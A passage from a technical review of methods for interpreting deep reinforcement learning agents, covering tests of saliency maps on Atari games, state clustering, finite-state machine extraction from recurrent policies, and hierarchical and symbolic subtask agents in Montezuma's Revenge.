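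Atrey and colleagues call such changes distortions and recommend changing the game's state instead. But changing the state can also alter too much at once, as when teleporting the player changes its distance from every enemy. The researchers call this a "fat-hand" intervention and prefer changes that keep the relevant concept intact, such as mirroring the wall of bricks.

The researchers ran their own experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set every part of the state. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They then made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same altered states.

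### Three claims put to the test

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick wall sideways, including the tunnel. The bright patch over the tunnel in the saliency map became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the scene. So the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having a general concept of a tunnel.

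The result doesn't rule out the original claim. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. The researchers also measured the saliency maps but not the paddle's movements, so we don't know where the agent would have sent the ball. Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode" in agents that had memory. The agents in this experiment had none, so it doesn't directly test for that mode.

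The second experiment concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright on the maps as the player. The agent may have been using the score to guide its route. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves sees the same scores at the same places, and could learn which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 time steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its usual pattern. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in the score's saliency.

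| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The object maps, which the paper concentrates on, give correlations from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the largest correlation in the table, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation. Some of that correlation may be an artifact, because the researchers recorded a saliency of zero for all the steps after an early death. The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one of the alterations, but its appendix shows them as significant for all but the fixed score. This discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, because a correlation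 can be significant and still very weak. The p-values are also consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, which successive moments of a game are not.

This experiment partly supports the maps. Altering the score harmed the agent's play, so the agent did depend on the display, as the bright patch suggested. Some of the harm may have come from unfamiliar screens, since a score of 3,000 at the start never occurs in ordinary play. The patch also looked much the same whether the agent kept playing fairly well or died early, so the map gave almost no information about how the agent used the score.

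The third claim was based on enemies in Amidar, which seemed to get brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of all five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames, and found at best a weak relationship. For the blur maps, the correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies did tend to be slightly brighter. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 for the blur maps and from −0.06 to 0.04 for the object maps. Distance was apparently not what made closer enemies slightly brighter in ordinary play. An agent could still avoid enemies without this pattern, for example by responding to the direction they are moving in.

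In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary deep networks to play Pong. The agents scored well, and their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made the computer opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to position their paddle by watching the opponent's, which constantly follows the ball and is therefore a good clue to the ball's height. The unfamiliar screen may explain part of the failure, but an agent that followed the ball would hardly need to see the other paddle.

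### Randomizing the network's weights

When a claim based on a map fails, the map may be wrong or the person may have misread it. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, make this criticism of the experiments by Atrey and colleagues, and they tested the maps without relying on human interpretation. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods. Two were the blur score and SARFA, the method that concentrates on the chosen action. The other three came from research on image classifiers:

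- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a plain color and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers the picture with thousands of random masks, and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain.

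The first test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on, making a new map each time. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so the map should look very different. If it doesn't, the map can't accurately describe the trained network.

Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. This is a serious failure because the output layer has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of summing over all actions made the maps depend much more on the weights.

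A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer, h′ its activity after a blur, and W the output weights. The blur score is then

S = ½‖W(h − h′)‖²

If we replace W with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score is ½nσ²‖h − h′‖², where n is the number of actions. So even with a random output layer, the map shows on average how much each blur changes the hidden layer. The trained network's map will look similar if most of those changes affect the value of at least one action. Scoring a single action uses only one row of W, and the change in that action's value can be positive or negative, so random weights scramble the map.

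LIME's maps kept the same outlines after randomization, most likely because the boundaries of its patches come from the picture, not from the network.

Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. The second test measures whether the map's brightest pixels matter most to the network. It starts from a screen that is entirely black or entirely random noise and reveals 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the picture, starting with those brightest on the map. If the map is good, the network's output should rise quickly. Huber and colleagues tracked two outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the situation is. The action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions, reflects the choice between moves.

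The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings to give each method a fair chance, and still no method did well consistently. Occlusion Sensitivity generally worked best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, although LIME did best in Breakout. The results also depended on how each method altered the picture. With black patches, Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA did very well when the test started from a black screen and very poorly when it started from noise. With gray patches or blurs, the reverse was true. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods at predicting the advantage from a noisy screen, until the researchers changed how two of the methods altered the picture.

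So there may be no single answer to which part of the screen mattered most. In Ms. Pac-Man, most of the methods frequently marked the score display as important, while SARFA never did in the maps the researchers examined. Both results could be right, because the score helps predict how much reward is still to come, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide first whether they want to explain the agent's choice of action or its forecast of reward. They also advise against adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable, because those maps may be convincing but fail to match what the network does.

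### Comparing maps with human gaze

Human eye movements provide another standard. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used eye-movement recordings of experts playing six games almost frame by frame, which gave the experts time to look at what they needed. The researchers trained a network to predict the experts' gaze, even on screens that only the agents had reached, and compared its predictions with the agents' blur maps.

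The average correlation between maps and human gaze was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 after training. During training, it rose with the game score, and the two had an average correlation of 0.813. But untrained networks have learned nothing about the game, and their maps already reached more than half the final correlation with gaze. Blur maps are always dark on a plain background, where people also seldom look, so the two partly agree even without training. The increase during training is therefore more informative than the overall level of agreement.

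Guo and colleagues also varied γ, which sets how much distant rewards count. In Breakout, the maps were brightest on the ball with γ = 0.9 and on the number of remaining lives with γ = 0.9999. We would expect this if the maps reflect what the agent has learned to rely on, since losing a life mostly affects distant rewards. This is better evidence for the maps than their match with human gaze, because the experimenters changed the agent and the maps changed as expected.

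They also used gaze to diagnose mistakes, by collecting frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game of rooms, keys and ladders, the maps matched human gaze less closely in these frames than in ordinary ones, while in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest they matched it more closely. The researchers suggest that the Montezuma's Revenge agent had failed to detect the danger, while the other two had detected it and then made a bad move. That is plausible, but the Pong agents above also had sensible maps, and their problem was that they followed the wrong paddle.

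Similarity to human gaze can't establish that a map is faithful, because an agent may play differently from a human. For the agents that copied hint pixels, a correct map looks nothing like human gaze, and a map that highlighted the ball and the paddle would be wrong even though it matched human gaze better. Gaze is also an incomplete record of human attention, since people keep track of objects in memory without looking at them.

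### Testing the methods on a machine we understand

Explanation methods can also be tested on something other than a neural network, where people already know the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari 2600. Engineers know exactly how the 6502 works, and a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors can run the original games.

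In one experiment, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two. The transistors perform small operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude from these results that some were specific to Donkey Kong. In another experiment, the activity of certain transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it.

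Disabling one transistor at a time is much like blurring one patch at a time. The result was correct, because Donkey Kong does not start without those transistors, but it gave a misleading idea of what the transistors do. Jonas and Kording concluded that methods for studying the brain should first be tested on complicated machines that people already understand.

They could not test gradient methods, because a digital chip works in jumps. A bit is either 0 or 1, so there is no small change to differentiate. The differentiable Atari emulator that Maier and colleagues presented in June 2026 gets around this by computing each jump twice, once exactly and once with a smooth approximation. If a program jumps to a new instruction when a bit is 1, the smooth version shifts gradually from one instruction address to the other as the bit goes from 0 to 1. The emulator combines the two values as

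output = soft + stop(hard − soft)

where hard is the exact value, soft is the smooth one, and stop(…) means that the calculation of derivatives treats the bracket as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the output is always exact, but its derivative is that of the smooth version.

The researchers demonstrated this on Space Invaders by asking which part of the screen the joystick controls, a question with an obvious answer, the cannon. The ordinary gradient was zero at every pixel because the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of the screen, and an infinitely small change doesn't move it to another column. A saliency map based on this gradient would be completely dark, wrongly suggesting that the joystick has no effect. When the researchers replaced the column selection with a smooth interpolation between columns, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon.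 They also asked which joystick direction moves the cannon to the right, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

The console's program and circuits show that the dark map is wrong, which nobody could have said for certain with a neural network. But the demonstration covers only one control in one game. Maier and colleagues have not ranked saliency methods against each other or applied them to a trained agent, and they stress that their gradients are substitutes for derivatives that don't exist. A method that succeeds on the console might still fail on a network, which has no engineer's plan behind it. Failure on the console would be more informative than success, since the console is easier to understand.

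### Using maps to decide what to test

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for finding hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening in the game. Annasamy and Sycara did this when they followed up a suspicious map by adding an extra pellet. A map can also suggest a specific test. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an agent that plays Pinball by nudging the table and ignoring the paddles. It steers the ball through a pipe four times, and each pass changes an icon on the screen. After the fourth change, the heat map shifts to a different pipe, and the agent starts nudging the ball toward that one. The agent may be using the icons to decide when to switch. An experimenter could test this by changing the icons back in the game's memory.

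Guo and colleagues propose looking for frames in which an agent's saliency map differs sharply from human gaze, because these frames are likely to yield useful hypotheses. This makes sense when there are thousands of frames, too many to inspect one by one.

However, researchers who test only what looks odd on a map will miss problems that the map doesn't reveal. The maps of the Pong agents, for example, looked reasonable and gave no particular reason to hide the opponent. Experiments are therefore worth running even when a map looks sensible. In a game with a dozen objects, researchers can move or hide each one in turn and watch what the agent does, without making a map first. Maps become more useful when combinations of objects matter, since a dozen objects already form 66 pairs, or when nobody has built a version of the game that allows such changes.

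## Can subtasks be found in a policy that was trained without them?

Saliency maps and experiments with hidden objects concern one decision at a time, but a strategy also involves how decisions fit together over hundreds of frames. A person might describe good play in Seaquest as a cycle of collecting divers and surfacing. DQN's training doesn't specify such subtasks, and the network has no memory of its earlier play. Its play might still fall into phases, and the network might represent frames from the same phase similarly.

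### A map of the network's activity

Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for phases in DQN agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor later published an extended version under the same title. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record 120,000 game states. For each one, store the screen, the Q-values and the activity of the last hidden layer, which has 512 units in this version of DQN.
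2. Compress the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Place every state on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together.
4. Color the points by time, by value estimate, or by features that the researchers wrote code to extract, such as the ball's direction or the remaining air.
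5. Look at the screens in each cluster and the order in which the agent visits the clusters, and describe what it is doing there.

In the third step, t-SNE turns the distances between states into probabilities, which are high for close pairs and near zero for distant ones. It does the same for the points on the map, then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Close neighbors tend to stay close, but the distance between separate clusters on the map means little.

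The researchers used the last hidden layer because the Q-values are weighted sums of its activity. Two screens that look different can be close together in that layer if the network treats them alike. Screens that look similar can also be far apart if the network treats them differently. In Seaquest, only a few pixels show whether the submarine is carrying a diver, but surfacing with a diver refills the air, while surfacing without one loses a life.

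In three clusters of Breakout states, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered this group of clusters, it stayed until the tunnel was finished, and every path out passed through a single point on the map. Beyond that point, the ball was either above the bricks or on its way back from them. Zahavy and colleagues called tunnel digging an option, a reusable policy for one subtask with conditions for starting and stopping. Coloring the map by time also showed that the agent was weak when few bricks were left, as the ball often repeated the same path without hitting any of them.

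In Seaquest, the map split mainly by air supply and by whether the submarine carried a diver. With a diver on board, the agent kept shooting until its air was critically low, then surfaced to refill. Without one, it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting there. It never entered the bottom third of the screen and never carried more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. Its value estimates didn't rise when it picked up a diver. So refilling the air looks like a subtask for this agent, but collecting divers doesn't.

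The Pacman clusters differed in the agent's location and the number of dots left. The agent collected the four bonus dots at specific times and always in the same order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In another cluster, the agent hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. States with a visible bonus box, worth 100 points, had low value estimates. The researchers attributed this to DQN's training, which sets every positive reward to 1.

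We learn much more about the agents' strategies from these descriptions than from a score, but people did most of the work. One reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the original paper, called the method "largely a manual process" and noted that related states could end up in several clusters. Clusters can also reflect what the screen looks like, since a Pacman screen with many dots differs from one with few dots whatever the network has learned. Zahavy and colleagues point to a bug in Breakout that sometimes let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. These states formed their own cluster, with values as high as after a finished tunnel, which suggests that the network represents more than the state of the wall. But the ball was also in an unusual place on these screens, so the evidence is weak.

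### From clusters to skills

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated the reading of the map with a model called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a game by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. The SAMDP replaces individual states with clusters of states, and single actions with moves between clusters, which can take many steps.

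To form the clusters, the researchers described each state by three numbers, its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and its value estimate. Standard k-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. Baram and colleagues changed the first step to compare each center with a window of states, up to w steps before and after the one being assigned. A single frame that strays toward another cluster is then usually assigned to the same cluster as the frames just before and after it.

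The model treats each move between clusters as a skill, defined only by the cluster where it starts and the cluster where it ends. Suppose an agent passes through clusters in this order:

A A A B B A A C

It leaves A twice, once for B and once for C, so the estimated probability of each exit is 1/2. It leaves B once, for A, so the estimated probability of that exit is 1. The record ends in C, so there is no estimate for exits from C. The skill from A to B takes 3 steps, and the skills from B to A and from A to C take 2 steps each.

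The games were deterministic and the agents made only 5 percent of their moves at random, so the probability of 1/2 probably arises because A combines two kinds of situation that lead to different places. If we give the second visit to A its own label, D, the sequence becomes A A A B B D D C and every exit has probability 1. Adding clusters can therefore always make the agent look more predictable, until every state has its own cluster and the model explains nothing.

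Baram and colleagues balanced four criteria to avoid this. The first favors clusters whose next cluster is predictable, the second favors clusters in which the agent stays for a long time, the third favors clusters whose points lie close together, and the fourth compares the model's values with the network's. They tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps, and chose the combination that ranked high on all four criteria. They limited the search to 15 to 25 clusters because smaller models seemed too simple and larger ones too cumbersome for a person to analyze, so the number of skills they found depended partly on human convenience.

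### Testing whether the model fits the agent

One test asks whether the model implies the same values as the network. The value of cluster i should be

vᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ + γ^kᵢⱼ vⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving to cluster j, Rᵢⱼ the discounted reward on the way, and kᵢⱼ the number of steps. In the example, suppose that moving from A to B earns a reward of 1, the other skills earn nothing, and the game ends in C. With γ = 0.99, the values of A and B come out at about 0.95 and 0.93. The researchers compared such values with the average of the network's own estimates in each cluster, and found them very similar in Breakout. However, they had already used this agreement to choose the model, so it isn't an independent test.

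Another test uses the model to work out the best exit from each cluster. In most clusters, the agent took that exit more often in games where it scored well. The chosen model also beat 10,000 models with randomly assigned clusters on every criterion. This is a weak test, because random clusters are not based on space or time, and almost any sensible grouping would do better.

The best test used the model to predict failure. Baram and colleagues estimated one set of transition probabilities from the agent's best games and another from its worst. They then watched new games and stopped each one as soon as its path through the clusters became more likely under the "worst" set. In Breakout, the games they didn't stop averaged 400 points, compared with 293 for all games. In Seaquest the averages were 6,780 and 5,641, and in Pacman 241 and 230. The agent played no better, because the procedure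 only filtered out games that were going badly. The results show that the clusters contain information about how a new game will turn out, but not that they are subtasks. A cluster of states with the ball in an awkward place would also predict a low score.

The transition probabilities were also sparse: each cluster led to only a few others. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) took this as a sign that the clusters correspond to definite periods of play. In their 20-cluster Breakout model, the cluster for digging the left tunnel had one main exit and a clear average image, while two others had several exits and blurred images. But we should expect sparse transitions even for an agent with no subtasks, because the ball moves smoothly and the next state is usually close to the current one. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the skills depend on the clustering method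 and inherit its artifacts, and that the model reveals little about how the agent carries out each skill.

### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

Recurrent agents have a memory, which might store their current subtask. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converted recurrent policies into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each labeled with an action. At every step it takes the action of its current state, reads a symbol that stands for the screen, and looks up the next state in a table.

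The agents' memory was a list of 32 continuous numbers, so the researchers first made it discrete. They recorded the memory and the screen features during play, and trained two small networks to compress them into codes and reconstruct them. Each unit of a code could only be −1, 0 or +1. The researchers then inserted these networks into the agent, so that all information had to pass through the codes. Where the agent's play suffered, they trained it further to match the original action probabilities. A code with 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but at most a few thousand occurred in play. Each distinct memory code became a state of the machine, and each distinct screen code became a symbol. A standard algorithm then merged states where doing so didn't change the machine's actions.

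The method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 tests on artificial tasks where the researchers knew the right answer. These were the results for Atari with one choice of code length:

| Game | Original score | States before merging | States after merging | Screen symbols after merging | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
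| Bowling | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 | 1,335 |

The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single screen symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway machine moves up at every step, while the Bowling machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. In Pong, by contrast, each symbol always leads to the same state, so the current screen determines the action and the machine needs no memory. The Breakout machine is a less faithful copy of the policy. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall, but the machine doesn't press it because the codes reproduce this rare situation badly.

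The states of a machine need not be subtasks, even when there are only eight of them. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging grouped very different situations together. One decision in the Ms. Pac-Man machine covered screens from the start, middle and end of the game, some with a ghost close by and some without.

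### Which branches affect the score?

Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the large machines from before the merging. Many states in these machines form long chains, in which each state always leads to the same next one. They drew each chain as one arrow, leaving only the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen. To test whether these decisions mattered, they removed the least-used branch at each decision point, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and let it play. They restored the branch only if the score fell by more than a set amount.

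| Game or task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

After pruning, the machines for all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, including Pong and Boxing, had no decision points left. They played without using the screen and scored at least as well as before. Before pruning, one Pong machine chose among three loops at the start of each point. It based this choice on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even points, but a single loop won just as reliably. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between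 two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. They repeated the analysis with R2D2, a stronger agent that scored about 381,000 in Seaquest, and again no decision points remained in any of the seven games.

In Pong, this machine needs only its memory, while that of Koul and colleagues needed only the screen. These results seem contradictory, but both can be right if the game unfolds the same way every time. The screen and a count of the steps then each show how far the game has progressed, which is enough to choose the next move.

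This also limits what the pruning shows about the original network. Danesh and colleagues used deterministic games, in which some fixed sequence of moves can always match an agent's score. They acknowledge this, but stress that the trained agents had not learned simple fixed sequences, and that nobody could have told from attention maps that the branches were unnecessary. The original network might react sensibly if something unexpected happened, whereas the pruned machine couldn't. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole from random starting positions, pruning left two decision points that make sense. At one, the machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity crosses a threshold. When the researchers tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes mostly produced different states, and the machines were hard to interpret.

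The phases that people see in an agent's play of a deterministic Atari game may be parts of a routine that would fail if the game changed. The Pacman agent collects the bonus dots in a fixed order, which could be a plan for covering the maze or a memorized route, and we can't tell which from a map of its states. For Breakout, a direct test would be to put a few bricks back into a finished tunnel. If the agent has a subtask of digging a tunnel, it should start digging again.

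### Phases in newer agents

Researchers have since tried to make the clusters more reliable. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found that a t-SNE map changed drastically when they used half as many states or a different random seed. They instead used a small network that learns a stable two-dimensional map while the agent trains, along with eight cluster centers. They tested it on games that generate new levels, so similar situations don't always look alike. In one of these games, Ninja, the goal is a mushroom. The cluster for approaching it depended on the wall at the right edge of the level. In one episode without the mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge and stayed in that cluster.

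Fifteen people watched clips from three games and mostly agreed that each cluster showed one consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. But they had received descriptions of the skills, so we don't know whether they would have named the clusters the same way without them. The training also pulls states toward clusters and feeds the cluster number back to the policy, so the method creates part of the structure it finds.

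Naming is also a problem in Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained a network to compress recorded play into discrete codes, then grouped the codes by similarity and by how often one followed another. In Seaquest, where the recordings came from partly trained agents, the clusters included "moving downwards," "moving to the right," "moving leftwards" and "filling oxygen." Only the last describes a goal, and two other clusters were both labelled "Exploration Variety." Designers can avoid this problem by giving an agent named subtasks before training. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) clustered the movements of a foraging agent. It describes a shift from broad exploratory loops to direct return trips, though the agent had no explicit mechanism for switching between modes.

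The number of phases is still hard to determine. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped agents' paths from starting positions that led to failures. It found three or four patterns in MountainCar, a simple driving task, at each of three thresholds for merging clusters, but hundreds in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, even at the loosest threshold.

Walking and running are promising places to look for phases because legs move in cycles. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tried 2 to 20 clusters and kept the number that made the next cluster most predictable, which was ten. The clusters followed one another in a regular order, from flight to landing on the front leg to pushing off again. But the same criterion worked badly for Walker2D and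 the four-legged Ant, because a cluster that mostly leads back to itself also counts as predictable. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) penalized such clusters and also took actions and next states into account. With the same policies, the average number of phases rose from 6.3 to 12.3 for Walker2D and from 6.0 to 10.3 for Ant.

One phase of the HalfCheetah policy had two main exits, like A in the example above. From the middle of a jump, the runner went on to its usual landing about 51 percent of the time and to a longer cycle with an extra landing about 45 percent of the time. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model of the policy's actions to each case and found that the body's tilting speed mattered more before the longer cycle. They concluded that the policy switches between the two based on this speed. However, the longer cycle may just result from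 a jump going slightly wrong, as the researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper. An experimenter could test this by changing the tilting speed in midair and comparing the landing when the policy receives the true speed with the landing when it still receives the old one.

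## Does training an agent on named subtasks make it understandable?

When researchers cluster the states of a trained network, they have to guess what each cluster is for. A designer can instead choose the subtasks before training, name each one (for example, "fetch the key"), and build an agent that has to choose among them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classes such hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable," along with decision trees and programs.

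### Options

The usual formal definition of a subtask policy comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action while the option is running.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability of stopping in each state.

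For an option called "open the door," I contains the states in which a door is present, π is the policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β becomes 1 when the door is open. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

A second policy picks a new option whenever the current one ends. The agent's next move depends on both the state and the active option. On the same screen, an explorer might go left if the option is "reach the key" and right if it is "reach the door." An observer who knows which option is active therefore has information that the screen doesn't provide.

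### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers often test these agents on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The explorer starts on a platform in the middle, climbs down to the lower right, gets past a moving skull, and reaches the key by the ladder on the left. The key earns 100 points. The explorer then has to go back up and open a door, which earns another 300. Nothing else in the room earns points. The best route takes more than 200 actions, according to *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018).

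DQN explores by making random moves, which almost never lead to the key. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says DQN failed because these moves never took it to a rewarding state, so it had nothing to learn from. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) gives average scores of 0 for DQN and 4.16 for the best earlier system. Subtasks help because the agent can earn a practice reward for reaching the first ladder long before it finds the key.

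Kulkarni and colleagues built hierarchical DQN from two networks. The meta-controller takes the screen as input and picks an object as the goal, based on the game reward it predicts for each choice. The controller receives the screen plus an extra image that marks the goal's location, and chooses joystick moves it predicts will reach the goal. A hand-built detector finds the objects, and the controller gets a reward when the explorer reaches the goal object. The researchers trained the controller on random goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. By then the agent consistently scored around 400.

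In a sample run, the meta-controller first chose the key as its goal, and the explorer ran into the skull. On the next attempt it chose the lower right ladder, then the key, then a door, and the controller reached all three. A viewer could have followed the goals throughout, but knowing the first goal was the key would not have helped them predict the collision.

### A planner that names the steps

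Lyu and colleagues put a written plan above the networks in a system called symbolic deep reinforcement learning. People define six locations, such as "middle platform" and "lower left ladder," and write rules for moving between them, taking the key and opening the door. They also write detectors that recognize these situations on the screen. This gives 13 possible subtasks, each with a symbolic description of where it starts and ends. These descriptions supply I and β, so the agent only has to learn π.

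Training repeats four steps:

1. The planner, a standard logic solver, looks for a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated value than the last plan. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, which encourages the planner to include them.
2. The controller trains a deep Q-network on each subtask in the plan, with a reward of 1 for finishing it and −1 for losing a life.
3. The meta-controller checks how often the controller finished each subtask over the last 100 episodes. A subtask with a success rate below 90 percent scores −100. Above that, the score is based on the reward from the game, with a cost of 10 to encourage shorter plans.
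4. The planner receives the updated values and tries to improve the plan. Training ends when it can't.

As a simplified example, suppose each learned subtask subtracts 10 points from a plan's value. A three-step plan that ends with the key is worth 100 − 30 = 70. A seven-step plan that continues to the door is worth 400 − 70 = 330 if the controller has learned all seven steps. If the controller still fails at the last step, the longer plan is worth 100 − 60 − 100 = −60, and the planner will choose the three-step plan.

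The final plan for the first room was:

1. Middle platform to lower right ladder, without the key
2. Lower right ladder to lower left ladder, without the key
3. Lower left ladder to the key (+100)
4. Key to lower left ladder, with the key
5. Lower left ladder to lower right ladder
6. Lower right ladder to middle platform
7. Middle platform to right door, with the key (+300)

The agent found the plan for getting the key after about 0.5 million training steps and reached 400 points after about 1.5 million. In the same tests, hierarchical DQN could not reliably score 400 points after 2.5 million steps. The controller learned ten of the 13 subtasks, and the planner dropped subtasks that were too hard or didn't contribute to the score.

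People defined the possible steps, but the planner chooses which to use and can change its choice. Lyu and colleagues also tested a taxi game in which the reward for delivering a passenger started at 50 and fell by 5 with each new task. When the delivery was no longer worth the trip, the planner switched to collecting a nearby coupon and ignoring the passenger. Agents trained with two other learning methods kept to their old route. A person could see what had changed by comparing the planner's old and new plans.

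### Learning the rules from play

Writing the rules by hand is a lot of work in a complicated game. *Creativity of AI* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presented an agent that learns them. People supply only a detector and five facts it can report: whether the explorer is at the middle ladder, right ladder, left ladder or right door, and whether the key is still in the room.

At first the agent has a single option, which is to move at random until one of these facts changes. Suppose the explorer wanders from the middle ladder to the right ladder while the key is still in its place. The symbolic states are

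before: {MiddleLadder, Key}

after: {RightLadder, Key}

The agent subtracts each set from the other and finds that RightLadder became true and MiddleLadder became false. It records these changes as the effects and everything that was true or false beforehand as the preconditions. Together they form a rule, called an action model, that a planner can use. The agent also creates an option with the same effects and trains a network to produce them. If the explorer later makes the same trip after taking the key, the agent records a second rule but reuses the option, because the effects are the same.

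| Method | What people supply | Training steps to score about 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical DQN | Object detector | About 4.3 million (Kulkarni and colleagues); not reliable at 2.5 million (Lyu and colleagues); more than 1.5 million (Jin and colleagues) |
| Symbolic deep reinforcement learning | Detector, locations and rules | About 1.5 million |
| Learned symbolic options | Detector and five facts | About 0.7 million |

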